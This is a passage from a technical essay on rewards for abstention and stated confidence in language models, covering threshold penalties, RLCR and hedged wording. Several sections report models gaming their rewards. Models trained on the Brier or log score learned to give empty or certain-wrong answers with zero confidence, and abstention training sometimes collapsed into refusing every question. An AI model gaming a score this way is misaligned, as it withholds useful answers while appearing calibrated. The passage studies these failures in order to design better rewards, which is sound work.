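| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

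The check lowered every model's score on ordinary accuracy. A penalty of 1 was enough to reverse this, even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. Without the check, stating the rule also raised every model's score at L = 1, most of all for Grok 4, which went from 0.02 to 0.22.

The gains in the third column come from choosing between two attempts. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, the researchers replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

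The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but without the check all four had negative average scores at the higher stakes of L = 3 and L = 9. They would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question, which scores 0. A negative average score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9.

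### Telling a model the rule

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be responding to the mere mention of abstention. Moon designed an experiment to separate this from following the threshold. It used four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, which gave 12 versions. The prompts stated the credit for abstaining, and half of them added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates on 500 short factual questions:

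| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reply line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the reply line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Abstention depended heavily on the reply line and hardly at all on the threshold t. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.5. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

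Moon also checked individual decisions. A model with fixed beliefs that abstains at one threshold should never answer the same question at a higher one. Without the reply line, the 12 versions broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst version did so on 40%. The experiment could not rule out that the stated threshold itself changed what a model believed. On a larger set of 1,000 questions, all 12 versions scored below zero at t = 0.75.

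Models might fail this way because they don't know how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon gave each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give that answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly at the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge for themselves how likely their answers were to be right, with the reply line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by only about 3 percentage points.

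Another option is to have a program, rather than the model, decide when to abstain. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used graded answers to convert its response into a realistic probability, and had a program apply the threshold. The program gave 46% of the answers at t = 0.5 (71% of them right), 17% at 0.75 (82% right) and 4% at 0.9 (89% right). At 0.5 this clearly outscored the reply line, but at 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of. The conversion also depended on the questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the program scored worse at t = 0.75 than it would have by abstaining on every question.

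These were small models, but a larger commercial one showed a similar weakness. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, announced various payoffs to GPT-5 mini on 14,267 PopQA questions and asked it to state its confidence. A correct answer always earned 1 point. The general formula gives the threshold that each set of payoffs implies:

| Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Questions answered |
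|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 77% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 74% |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 69% |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 65% |

GPT-5 mini answered fewer questions at an implied threshold of 0.6 than at 0.8, although a higher threshold should lead to fewer answers. Mentioning a penalty or a reward for abstaining affected how often the model answered more than the implied threshold did. With a penalty of 1 and no stated reward, it answered 85% of the questions, and a reward of 0.2 cut this to 69%. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered the share by only another 4 percentage points. At a reward of 0.4, adding five general principles, such as "Always tell the truth", reduced the share from 69% to 56%.

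Zong and colleagues also tried extreme point values. With 100 points for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining, answering has the higher expected score whenever the model's confidence is above about 1.4%. With 1 point for a correct answer, −100 for an error and the same 0.4 for abstaining, the threshold is 99.4%. GPT-5 mini should therefore have answered almost everything in the first case and very little in the second. It gave 94% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones in the first case, and 91% and 53% in the second. When abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, abstaining was always the better choice, but the model still gave 68% of its correct answers.

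One result did match the theory, in which the threshold depends only on the ratios between payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 changed the share of questions answered by only 2 percentage points.

These experiments described a score to the model but did not train the model on it. They therefore tested how well models follow an instruction, and their results do not show that the score itself is unsound. Training on the score creates an actual incentive, although training one model to follow many different thresholds has its own difficulties.

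### Do penalties make models abstain too much?

Penalties teach a model to withhold some answers it could have got right, which is partly intended. Suppose a model has a belief of 0.85 in each of 100 answers. With L = 9, giving them all would score 85 − 135 = −50 on average, so the model does best to abstain on all of them. It withholds 85 correct answers to avoid 15 wrong ones. A designer who thinks this is a bad trade should choose a lower penalty. With L = 3, giving all 100 answers would score 85 − 45 = 40 on average.

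The score discourages abstaining more than the threshold requires. A model that abstains when its belief p is above t gives up (p − t)/(1 − t) points on average, or 0.4 points per question in the example with L = 3.

Abstaining on every question always scores exactly 0 and requires no knowledge. If fewer than a fraction t of a model's answers are right, it can improve its score by abstaining every time, though it would do better still by learning which answers to keep. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues (2026) showing that reinforcement learning with an option to abstain can collapse into abstaining on every question.

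Models can abstain too much even with no penalty. Zong and colleagues simply told models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know. GPT-5 mini then answered 29% of the PopQA questions, and Llama 3 8B, a smaller open model from Meta, answered 0.2%. The researchers also had models give their best guess after each abstention, to check whether the withheld answer was right. With the simple instruction, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its wrong answers but gave only 47% of its correct ones. With the full prompt, which combined payoffs, a request for confidence and the five principles, it withheld 64% of its wrong answers and gave 81% of its correct ones.

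They conclude that the full prompt avoids "severe over-abstention", but whether it is better depends on the threshold. Per 100 questions, the full prompt produced about 14 more correct answers than the simple instruction and about 14 more wrong ones. That is an improvement only if a wrong answer does less harm than a correct answer does good, which means L is below about 1. The full prompt set payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining, which imply a threshold of 0.7. Under those payoffs, GPT-5 mini scored 0.34 points per question with the full prompt. It would have scored 0.40 by abstaining on everything and 0.45 with the simple instruction. GPT-5 mini was therefore still answering too often under the full prompt's own payoffs.

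### Who should set the threshold

The penalty L is the number of correct answers needed to offset one wrong one, and the right value depends on how people will use the answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. Any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 fits that ranking.

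When the prompt states the scoring rule, whoever writes the question chooses the confidence threshold for answering. This works for tests, but Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify a threshold. In ordinary use, the developer therefore has to choose a default, or vary the penalty for wrong answers by subject and train the model to judge how serious an error would be.

If the threshold varies and the model isn't told its value, penalizing wrong answers and giving credit for abstaining can lead to different behavior. Suppose a model cannot tell whether a question has a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, and thinks the two equally likely. With penalties, L is 1 or 9, which averages 5, so the model should answer when its confidence is above 5/6, or about 0.83. With credits, abstaining earns 0.5 or 0.9, which averages 0.7, so it should answer when its confidence is above 0.7. The two versions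 are equivalent at any known threshold t, but converting credits to penalties multiplies the differences between scores by 1/(1 − t), which gives questions with high thresholds more weight.

Even a well-chosen default threshold will not suit everyone who asks the same question. If the model's belief in "1931" is 0.6, someone with a threshold of 0.5 would want to hear that answer, while someone with a threshold of 0.9 would want the model to abstain. If the model stated its confidence along with the answer, each of them could apply their own threshold.

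## Rewarding an answer together with a stated confidence

A model that states a confidence chooses which answer to give and how confident to say it is. A proper score rewards an honest confidence in whatever answer the model gives, but it doesn't necessarily reward giving the best answer.

Under the Brier score, an honest report scores −p(1 − p) on average, where p is the answer's chance of being right. For the bridge question, "1931, 60%" averages −0.24, "1932, 25%" averages −0.19, and "the year 3000, 0%" gets 0, the highest possible score. All three reports are honest, but the last scores highest because its answer is certain to be wrong, which makes the outcome perfectly predictable.

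### Adding a point for a correct answer

Damani and colleagues solve this by adding 1 point for a correct answer to the Brier score. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A model that states a confidence r earns

1 − (1 − r)² = 2r − r² if its answer is right, and −r² if it is wrong.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is

p(2r − r²) − (1 − p)r² = 2pr − r² = p² − (r − p)².

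Whatever answer the model gives, its average reward is highest when it states r = p, and that reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best to give its most likely answer and state that answer's true probability. On average, "1931, 60%" now earns 0.36, "1932, 25%" earns 0.06, and "the year 3000, 0%" still earns 0.

RLCR is a special case of Frongillo and Kash's method for pairing a choice with an estimate of how well it will do. If r is the stated confidence and X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, setting g(r) = r² in their formula gives 2rX − r², which is RLCR's reward.

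If the bonus is too small relative to the Brier penalty, a model can score higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong. Suppose a designer doubles the Brier penalty to penalise miscalibration more heavily but keeps the bonus at 1. An honest report then earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, so it beats any answer with less than an even chance of being right.

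The log score does worse. With a bonus of 1, an honest report earns p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), using natural logarithms, and this is negative when p is below about 0.65. The table gives the expected score of an honest report under each reward:

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Brier + 1 (RLCR) | Doubled Brier + 1 | Log + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
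| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If "1931" had a 60% chance of being right, a model trained to the optimum would give that answer under the doubled Brier penalty, but under the log score it would give an answer certain to be wrong. If its best candidate had a 40% chance, under both rules it would give an answer certain to be wrong.

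Damani and colleagues prove a rule for rewards that combine a fixed bonus with a proper score. At every confidence p, the bonus must be at least as large as the loss for a right answer minus the loss for a wrong answer. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the log score it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough for every belief.

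### The general condition

The bonus for a correct answer can also vary with the stated confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, analyse any pair of smooth payments, f(c) for a right answer with confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. They prove that honest confidence and the best available answer are together an optimal policy exactly when three things hold:

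- c f′(c) = −(1 − c) g′(c) at every confidence c.
- f never falls, and g never rises, as c increases.
- f(0) ≥ g(0), where these are the limits of the payments as c approaches zero.

The equation comes from the choice of confidence. At a belief of p, raising the stated confidence slightly changes the expected score at the rate p f′(c) + (1 − p) g′(c). This must be zero at c = p, or the model could gain by shading its report up or down. If the equation holds at every confidence, the rate equals

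f′(c) (p − c)/(1 − c).

When f is increasing, the expected score rises as the stated confidence approaches p from below and falls once it passes p, so the score is highest at the honest report.

The condition at zero arises because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. The expected score of an honest report is p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), and its slope is f(p) − g(p), the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers. Since f never falls and g never rises, this gap is smallest at zero confidence. If the gap isn't negative there, a more likely answer never has a lower expected score. If f is also strictly increasing, each answer's expected score is highest only when the stated confidence is honest, and a more likely answer always has a higher expected score.

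A designer who already has a smooth proper score therefore only needs to check that, at zero confidence, a right answer is rewarded at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR just passes, because both rewards are 0. The doubled Brier penalty fails, because a right answer gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0. The log score with a bonus also fails, because a right answer gets minus infinity.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, point out that under RLCR the lowest reward for a right answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one. They suggest that this may make learning sensitive to the training data. It could matter on hard questions. By the formula p², raising the chance of being right from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward under RLCR, compared with 0.1 under right-or-wrong grading. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 under RLCR.

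One of their remedies multiplies the Brier penalty by a third. An honest report then earns an expected (2p + p²)/3, so raising p from 0 to 10% adds 0.07. However, the penalty for misstating confidence is also only a third as large. Another remedy guarantees at least 1 point for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one, and lets the designer set the size of the calibration term separately for each case. If the two sizes differ, the designer should check that the score is still proper. For example, if the squared gap counts twice as much for wrong answers as for right ones, a model that believes it has a 60% chance of being right maximizes its expected score by stating 43%.

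### A confidence as a series of threshold tests

RLCR is closely related to the rule for abstaining in the previous section, where a right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Suppose a model states a confidence c, and a program uses it to take that test at every threshold t between 0 and 1. The program submits the model's answer when t is below c and abstains when t is above it. If the test at threshold t counts with weight w(t), the totals are

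f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a right answer, and

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

With the weight w(t) = 2(1 − t), the first integral is 2c − c². The second is −c², because the factor 1 − t cancels and leaves the integral of −2t. These are RLCR's rewards for right and wrong answers. The weights add up to 1, so RLCR's reward is a weighted average of the rewards from threshold tests. A right answer at 60% confidence gets a reward of 0.84 because 84% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.6.

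This also explains why RLCR works. If a model states its true probability of being correct, the program submits the answer at exactly the thresholds where answering beats abstaining. If the model overstates that probability, the program also submits at some thresholds where answering loses points on average. If it understates, the program abstains at some thresholds where answering would gain points. An answer that is more likely to be correct scores at least as well at every threshold, and so at least as well when averaged across them.

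The weight 2(1 − t) looks less arbitrary in the version of the test that gives credit for abstaining. Converting penalties to credits multiplies score differences by 1 − t, which is already a factor in the weight. RLCR is therefore the unweighted average of the credit tests over all thresholds, apart from a constant and a change of scale.

Tan and colleagues prove that every pair of payments that meets their condition is a weighted series of threshold tests plus two fixed payments, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, with the payment for right answers at least as large. They note that Shuford, Albert and Massengill derived an almost identical formula in 1966, but without requiring that better answers earn more. The doubled Brier penalty with a bonus of 1 also consists of threshold tests, but it subtracts a fixed 1 point for a right answer, which makes answers that are sure to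 be wrong attractive.

A designer may want the model to state its confidence when it is fairly sure and abstain otherwise. Under RLCR, an honest answer has an expected reward of p², so giving a reward of t² for abstaining makes abstention better exactly when p is below t. For a threshold of 0.5, that reward is 0.25. This requires a grader that can distinguish an abstention from a wrong answer.

Tan and colleagues propose a different construction that needs no separate category for abstentions. They choose a confidence t and subtract f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. Applied to RLCR, this makes the expected score of an honest report (p − t)², which they prove rises with p above t. However, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, now scores t², so a real answer beats it only if p is above 2t. At t = 0.6, even an answer that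 is certain to be right scores only 0.16, while one that is certain to be wrong scores 0.36. A designer who uses this construction with RLCR should therefore set t to half the intended threshold.

### What RLCR did in training

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each prompt had eight paragraphs, and the researchers removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence.

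They compared RLCR with training on right-or-wrong grading. They also tried adding a second 7-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The table shows results on HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs, and averages over six other tests of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are sorted into ten groups by confidence. Ranking is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidences carry no information about which answers are right.

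| | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong grading | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the other tests it had the lowest calibration error, but at 0.21 the error was still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when it answered the same question several times.

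Training on mathematics gave similar results. RLCR and right-or-wrong grading had nearly the same accuracy (72.7% and 72.9%), but RLCR had a lower calibration error (0.10 against 0.26). The classifier also had a calibration error of 0.10, and it ranked answers better than RLCR did (0.78 against 0.67).

The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. When the model trained on right-or-wrong grading wrote the same kind of analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its error was still 0.09, and its outputs were less than half as long.

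They also trained a model with a single threshold test that gave half a point for abstaining, then asked it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its calibration error was 0.31, about ten times that of RLCR. This fits the theory, since a test with a 0.5 threshold gives the model no incentive to distinguish a belief of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

RLCR's results depend on the starting model. With Qwen3-8B, a newer model, Damani and colleagues reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. Wang, Luo and colleagues (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) trained the same model with RLCR on mathematics and found a likely reason for the small improvement. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they mostly stated high confidence even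 when their answers were wrong. After RLCR, the stated confidences were still bunched at a few high values. Accuracy was 39% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only about 10% lower.

In this kind of training, a model receives rewards only for the confidences it states. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, training pushes the model towards or away from each confidence value with a strength proportional to how often the model already states it. If a model almost never says "20%", training does little to make it say "20%" more often, even when that is the honest report.

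Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples before RLCR, so that it starts with a wider range of confidences. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 were right, for instance, the target was 80% for the right responses and 30% for the wrong ones. They used equal numbers of examples at each target, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning only in the right responses. With this step, the calibration error on eight general question sets fell from 31% to 18%, and accuracy rose slightly.

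### When training produces wrong answers on purpose

Several experiments have tested whether models learn to give answers that are certain to be wrong when the score favours them. Damani and colleagues took the model they had trained on right-or-wrong grading and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with 0 confidence, which earned a perfect Brier score.

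When the same reward was used to train only the analysis and the confidence, not the reasoning or answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. A designer can thus also solve the problem by keeping the Brier score from affecting the answer. The calibration error was 0.08, but the ranking score was only 0.53, much worse than RLCR's 0.69.

They also tested the log score with a bonus of 1 on an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, but could instead give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. Most predictions had a chance of being right well below the cut-off of 0.65. Under the log score, the model gave an invalid answer nearly every time and had an accuracy of 0%, while under RLCR its accuracy was 34.4% and its calibration error 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score kept an accuracy of 59.5%. Every question in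 that test included both relevant paragraphs, so the test would not have shown a failure that occurs only when paragraphs are missing.

Tan and colleagues looked for that kind of failure. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller relative of Damani and colleagues' model, on a similar version of HotpotQA and measured accuracy separately by the number of relevant paragraphs left in the prompt:

| Reward | Both paragraphs | One paragraph | Neither |
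|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier + 1 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log + 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth when both paragraphs were present and by more than half when neither was. The log score, which has the higher cut-off, reduced accuracy more at every level. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This response came from a threshold that nobody had chosen, and a designer who looked only at calibration would not have noticed it. Some designers would still welcome the response when a question is hard.

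The cut-offs did not predict the results on every dataset. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy was between 39% and 53% under right-or-wrong grading but almost exactly zero under both the doubled Brier penalty and the log score with a bonus, although the theory predicts that a model would still answer the questions it was fairly sure of. On the hardest third of BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, accuracy under right-or-wrong grading was 32%, which is below both cut-offs, but the doubled penalty left it at 32% and the log score only reduced it to 27%. The theory identifies the policy the reward favours, but training may not reach that policy or may overshoot it. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when training departs from the theory to future work.

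The log score can be made safe if the model cannot state extreme confidences. Tan and colleagues multiplied the log score by about 0.19 and kept the bonus for a correct answer at 1. The expected score of an honest report therefore rose with p, the probability that the answer was correct, unless p was below 1/203, which is just under the lowest confidence the model could state, 1/202. Accuracy on the modified HotpotQA was almost the same as under right-or-wrong grading.

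### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

Many rewards satisfy Tan and colleagues' condition, and a model that perfectly maximised a strict one would give the same reports whichever strict one was used. But real models report imperfectly, so it matters that these rewards penalise mistakes differently. RLCR, like the Brier score, penalises overstating confidence as much as understating it.

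Tan and colleagues arrange a family of rewards from those that are gentler on overconfidence to those that are gentler on underconfidence. At one end is right-or-wrong grading, which charges nothing for misstated confidence. At the other is a reward that pays c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. They call it the Brier-log hybrid, because it resembles half of RLCR's reward at low confidences and the log score at high ones. "Overconfidence-4" and "Underconfidence-4" are two of the rewards in between. Each row gives the weight on each threshold test and the expected loss from a misstatement when the belief is 0.6:

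| Reward | Weight on threshold t | Loss from stating 0.8 | Loss from stating 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | All at t = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | Proportional to (1 − t)/(1 + 4t) | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| RLCR | 2(1 − t) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | Proportional to (1 − t)/(5 − 4t) | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 1 | 0.077 | 0.038 |

Rows further down the table put more weight on higher thresholds, where wrong answers lose more points. Under the hybrid, overstating confidence by 20 percentage points lowers the score about twice as much as understating it by the same amount.

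The trained models mostly followed this order. Right-or-wrong grading produced the most overconfident models, and average confidence relative to accuracy tended to fall as the reward moved towards the hybrid. The trend held for every combination of dataset and model except one, in which many outputs had formatting errors. On BigMath, the RLCR and hybrid models were both well calibrated.

Accuracy on the easiest third of DeepMath-103K problems was lower under the hybrid (33%) than under RLCR (51%) or right-or-wrong grading (53%). The hybrid's two rewards satisfy the condition, so the drop cannot be explained by an optimal policy of giving answers that are certain to be wrong. It may have occurred because the hybrid adds little reward for better answers when the chance of being right is low. At p = 0.4, an honest report has an expected reward of about 0.09 under the hybrid, 0.16 under RLCR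 and 0.4 under right-or-wrong grading.

The choice of reward also affects how a model should round its confidence. Models usually state confidence as a whole percentage, and Tan and colleagues prove that the best permitted value is always the one just above or just below the true probability. If a model could report only 50% or 90%, it should switch to 90% at a belief of 0.7 under RLCR but at about 0.75 under the hybrid. With whole percentages, the difference is negligible.

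### Partial credit and unanswerable questions

These results assume that every answer is either completely right or completely wrong. Tan and colleagues list partial credit as an open problem. Putting a fractional grade into RLCR's formula can give a higher expected reward to an answer with a lower expected grade. Let X be the grade, between 0 and 1, and r the stated confidence, so that the reward is X − (r − X)². An answer that is certain to get half credit has a reward of 0.5 if the model states 0.5. An answer with a 70% chance of full credit and a 30% chance of none has an expected reward of only 0.7² = 0.49 if the model states 0.7.

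The other form of RLCR's reward, 2rX − r², avoids this. The two forms are identical when X is 0 or 1, but with fractional grades, a model that reports its expected grade gets an expected reward equal to the square of that grade under the second form. This is 0.25 for the certain half credit and 0.49 for the gamble. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer with the highest expected grade and reporting that grade truthfully. But a report of 0.5 could mean either that the answer is certainly half right or that it has an even chance of being completely right, and the model would have to report more than one number to distinguish these cases.

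If a prompt lacks the information needed to answer a question, the model could answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or it could guess with a confidence near 0. Tan and colleagues leave open which a designer should encourage. Which one RLCR rewards depends on the grader's rule. If the grader accepts "not enough information" as the correct answer to an unanswerable question, giving that answer with 100% confidence earns 1 point. If the grader always counts it as wrong, it can never earn more than 0, and any guess with some chance of matching the reference answer does better on average.

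Accepting "not enough information" as an answer can also lead an unsure model to leave out its best guess. Suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to the question being unanswerable and a 40% probability to the answer being 1931. The expected reward is 0.25 for the claim and 0.16 for the guess, so the model does best to say "not enough information, 50%" and omit 1931. The grader also has to treat the claim as a statement about the question. If it accepted "I don't know" as a correct description of the model's own state, a model could give that response with 100% confidence every time and get the maximum reward without answering anything.

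RLCR also rewards only one answer at a time. For the bridge, the best report is "1931, 60%", which omits that 1932 is the main alternative. Damani and colleagues consider it generally impractical for a model to list and score every possible answer, but a model could report a few candidates with a probability for each. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on RLCR to train models to reason about distributions of answers.

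## Hedged wording and lists of possible answers

Someone who thinks a bridge opened in 1931 but isn't sure is more likely to say "probably 1931", "in the 1930s", or "1931 or 1932" than "1931, 60%". People call all three hedging, but each needs its own kind of score because "probably" expresses a confidence in one answer, "the 1930s" is a vaguer claim, and "1931 or 1932" is a list of candidates.

### Words that stand for probabilities

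Suppose a designer scores "unlikely" as 0.2, "possibly" as 0.5 and "very likely" as 0.9. The words are then a finite menu. Under the Brier score, the model does best to choose the word whose number is nearest to its belief, so the best word changes at 0.35 and 0.7, the midpoints. RLCR's reward, which adds a point for a correct answer, has the same cut-offs:

| Word | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Best when the belief is |
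|---|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" (0.2) | 0.36 | −0.04 | below 0.35 |
| "possibly" (0.5) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 to 0.7 |
| "very likely" (0.9) | 0.99 | −0.81 | above 0.7 |

With the same dictionary, the log score moves the cut-offs to about 0.34 and 0.73. Each score elicits the right word for its own cut-offs, but a word conveys only a range of probabilities. If most of the answers that a model calls "very likely" have a 72% chance of being right, readers who take the phrase to mean 90% will trust them too much, even though the model is following its best policy. A larger vocabulary reduces this problem.

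Without a dictionary that maps tones to probabilities, nothing determines which tone is honest at a belief of 0.6. A grader that ignores tone gives every tone the same score, and one that responds to tone by an unstated rule rewards whatever wording that rule happens to score higher.

People also disagree about what the words mean. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that readers differ substantially in how they perceive hedges, and suggests representing each hedge by a distribution of readings instead of an average. This changes the incentive. If the Brier score uses the number that a randomly chosen reader attaches to a word, the expected loss is

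p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + v,

where m is the average reading and v is the variance of the readings. Suppose half of readers take "possibly" to mean 0.3 and half take it to mean 0.7, while everyone agrees on the other two words. The average is still 0.5, but the variance adds 0.04 to the loss. "Possibly" is now the best word only for beliefs between about 0.42 and 0.65, so the score steers the model away from ambiguous words.

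*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a way to build such a dictionary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated hedging phrases, from "I have no idea" to expressions of near-certainty. Three small language models rated, from 0 to 100, how confident sentences containing these phrases sounded, and the researchers fitted a distribution to each phrase's ratings. Since the raters were language models, a designer would need to check that people read the phrases the same way.

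*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated by default and improved only with explicit prompting or fine-tuning. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) analysed 685,000 responses from up to 20 models to science and mathematics questions. It found similar problems with numerical confidences, which were systematically biased and only weakly related to correctness. The best-calibrated measure was how often a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly.

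### Scoring what a reader concludes

A designer can avoid writing a dictionary by scoring the forecast that a reader makes after reading the text. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. The model writes a paragraph on a topic, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is the log score of that forecast, which is strictly proper, so the best paragraph leads the reader to the right probabilities, whatever mixture of words and numbers it uses.

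They trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, in two steps. First, they sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another model summarise them, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They fine-tuned Llama on these summaries so that it would already use a range of hedges before the second step. Second, they used reinforcement learning with questions from TriviaQA. Human readers would have been too slow for this step, so one trained model extracted the possible answers from each paragraph and another assigned each answer a probability.

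Because this artificial reader judged each answer separately, its probabilities did not have to add up to 1, and a paragraph that led it to give every candidate 100% would have received the highest possible log score. To prevent this, Band and colleagues subtracted λ times the gap between the total and 1 from the score. Raising the total from 1 to s can add at most log s to the expected score, which is less than s − 1, so the penalty outweighs the gain whenever λ is above 1.

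Both human and simulated readers made much better-calibrated forecasts from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of a model trained only to be correct, and their forecasts were at least about as accurate. Simulated readers' forecasts were also better calibrated on science questions unlike those in training. Readers were instructed to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply to people who rely entirely on the text. A reader with other information might combine it badly with even a well-calibrated paragraph.

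A model can also hedge by stating what information it lacks. *Diagnostic Uncertainty* trains models to make statements such as "I don't know how to find the length of side AB". Such a statement can be tested, unlike a general expression of doubt, and the paper does so by giving the model the missing information and checking whether its answers improve. Supplying the information named by the trained models led to 8% higher accuracy than supplying the information named by models that were only prompted.

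### Vaguer claims

When Band and colleagues tested their models on biographies, even the model that had completed only the first step made more accurate claims than the one trained to be correct. They attributed this to a higher share of less precise claims, which still count as correct.

A vague claim is always at least as probable as a precise claim that implies it. Suppose the model gives 1931 a 60% chance, 1932 a 25% chance and 1930 a 10% chance, leaving 5% for years outside the 1930s. Then "1931" is right with probability 0.6, "the 1930s" with probability 0.95, and "some time in the last thousand years" with probability 1. A grader that accepts all true claims therefore gives the highest expected score to the vaguest one. RLCR has the same problem, since an honest report earns 0.36 on average for the year, 0.90 for the decade and 1 for the millennium.

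To counter this, the designer has to put a value on specificity. Let a correct year earn 1 point, a correct decade earn d points and a false claim earn 0. The model should then name the year when

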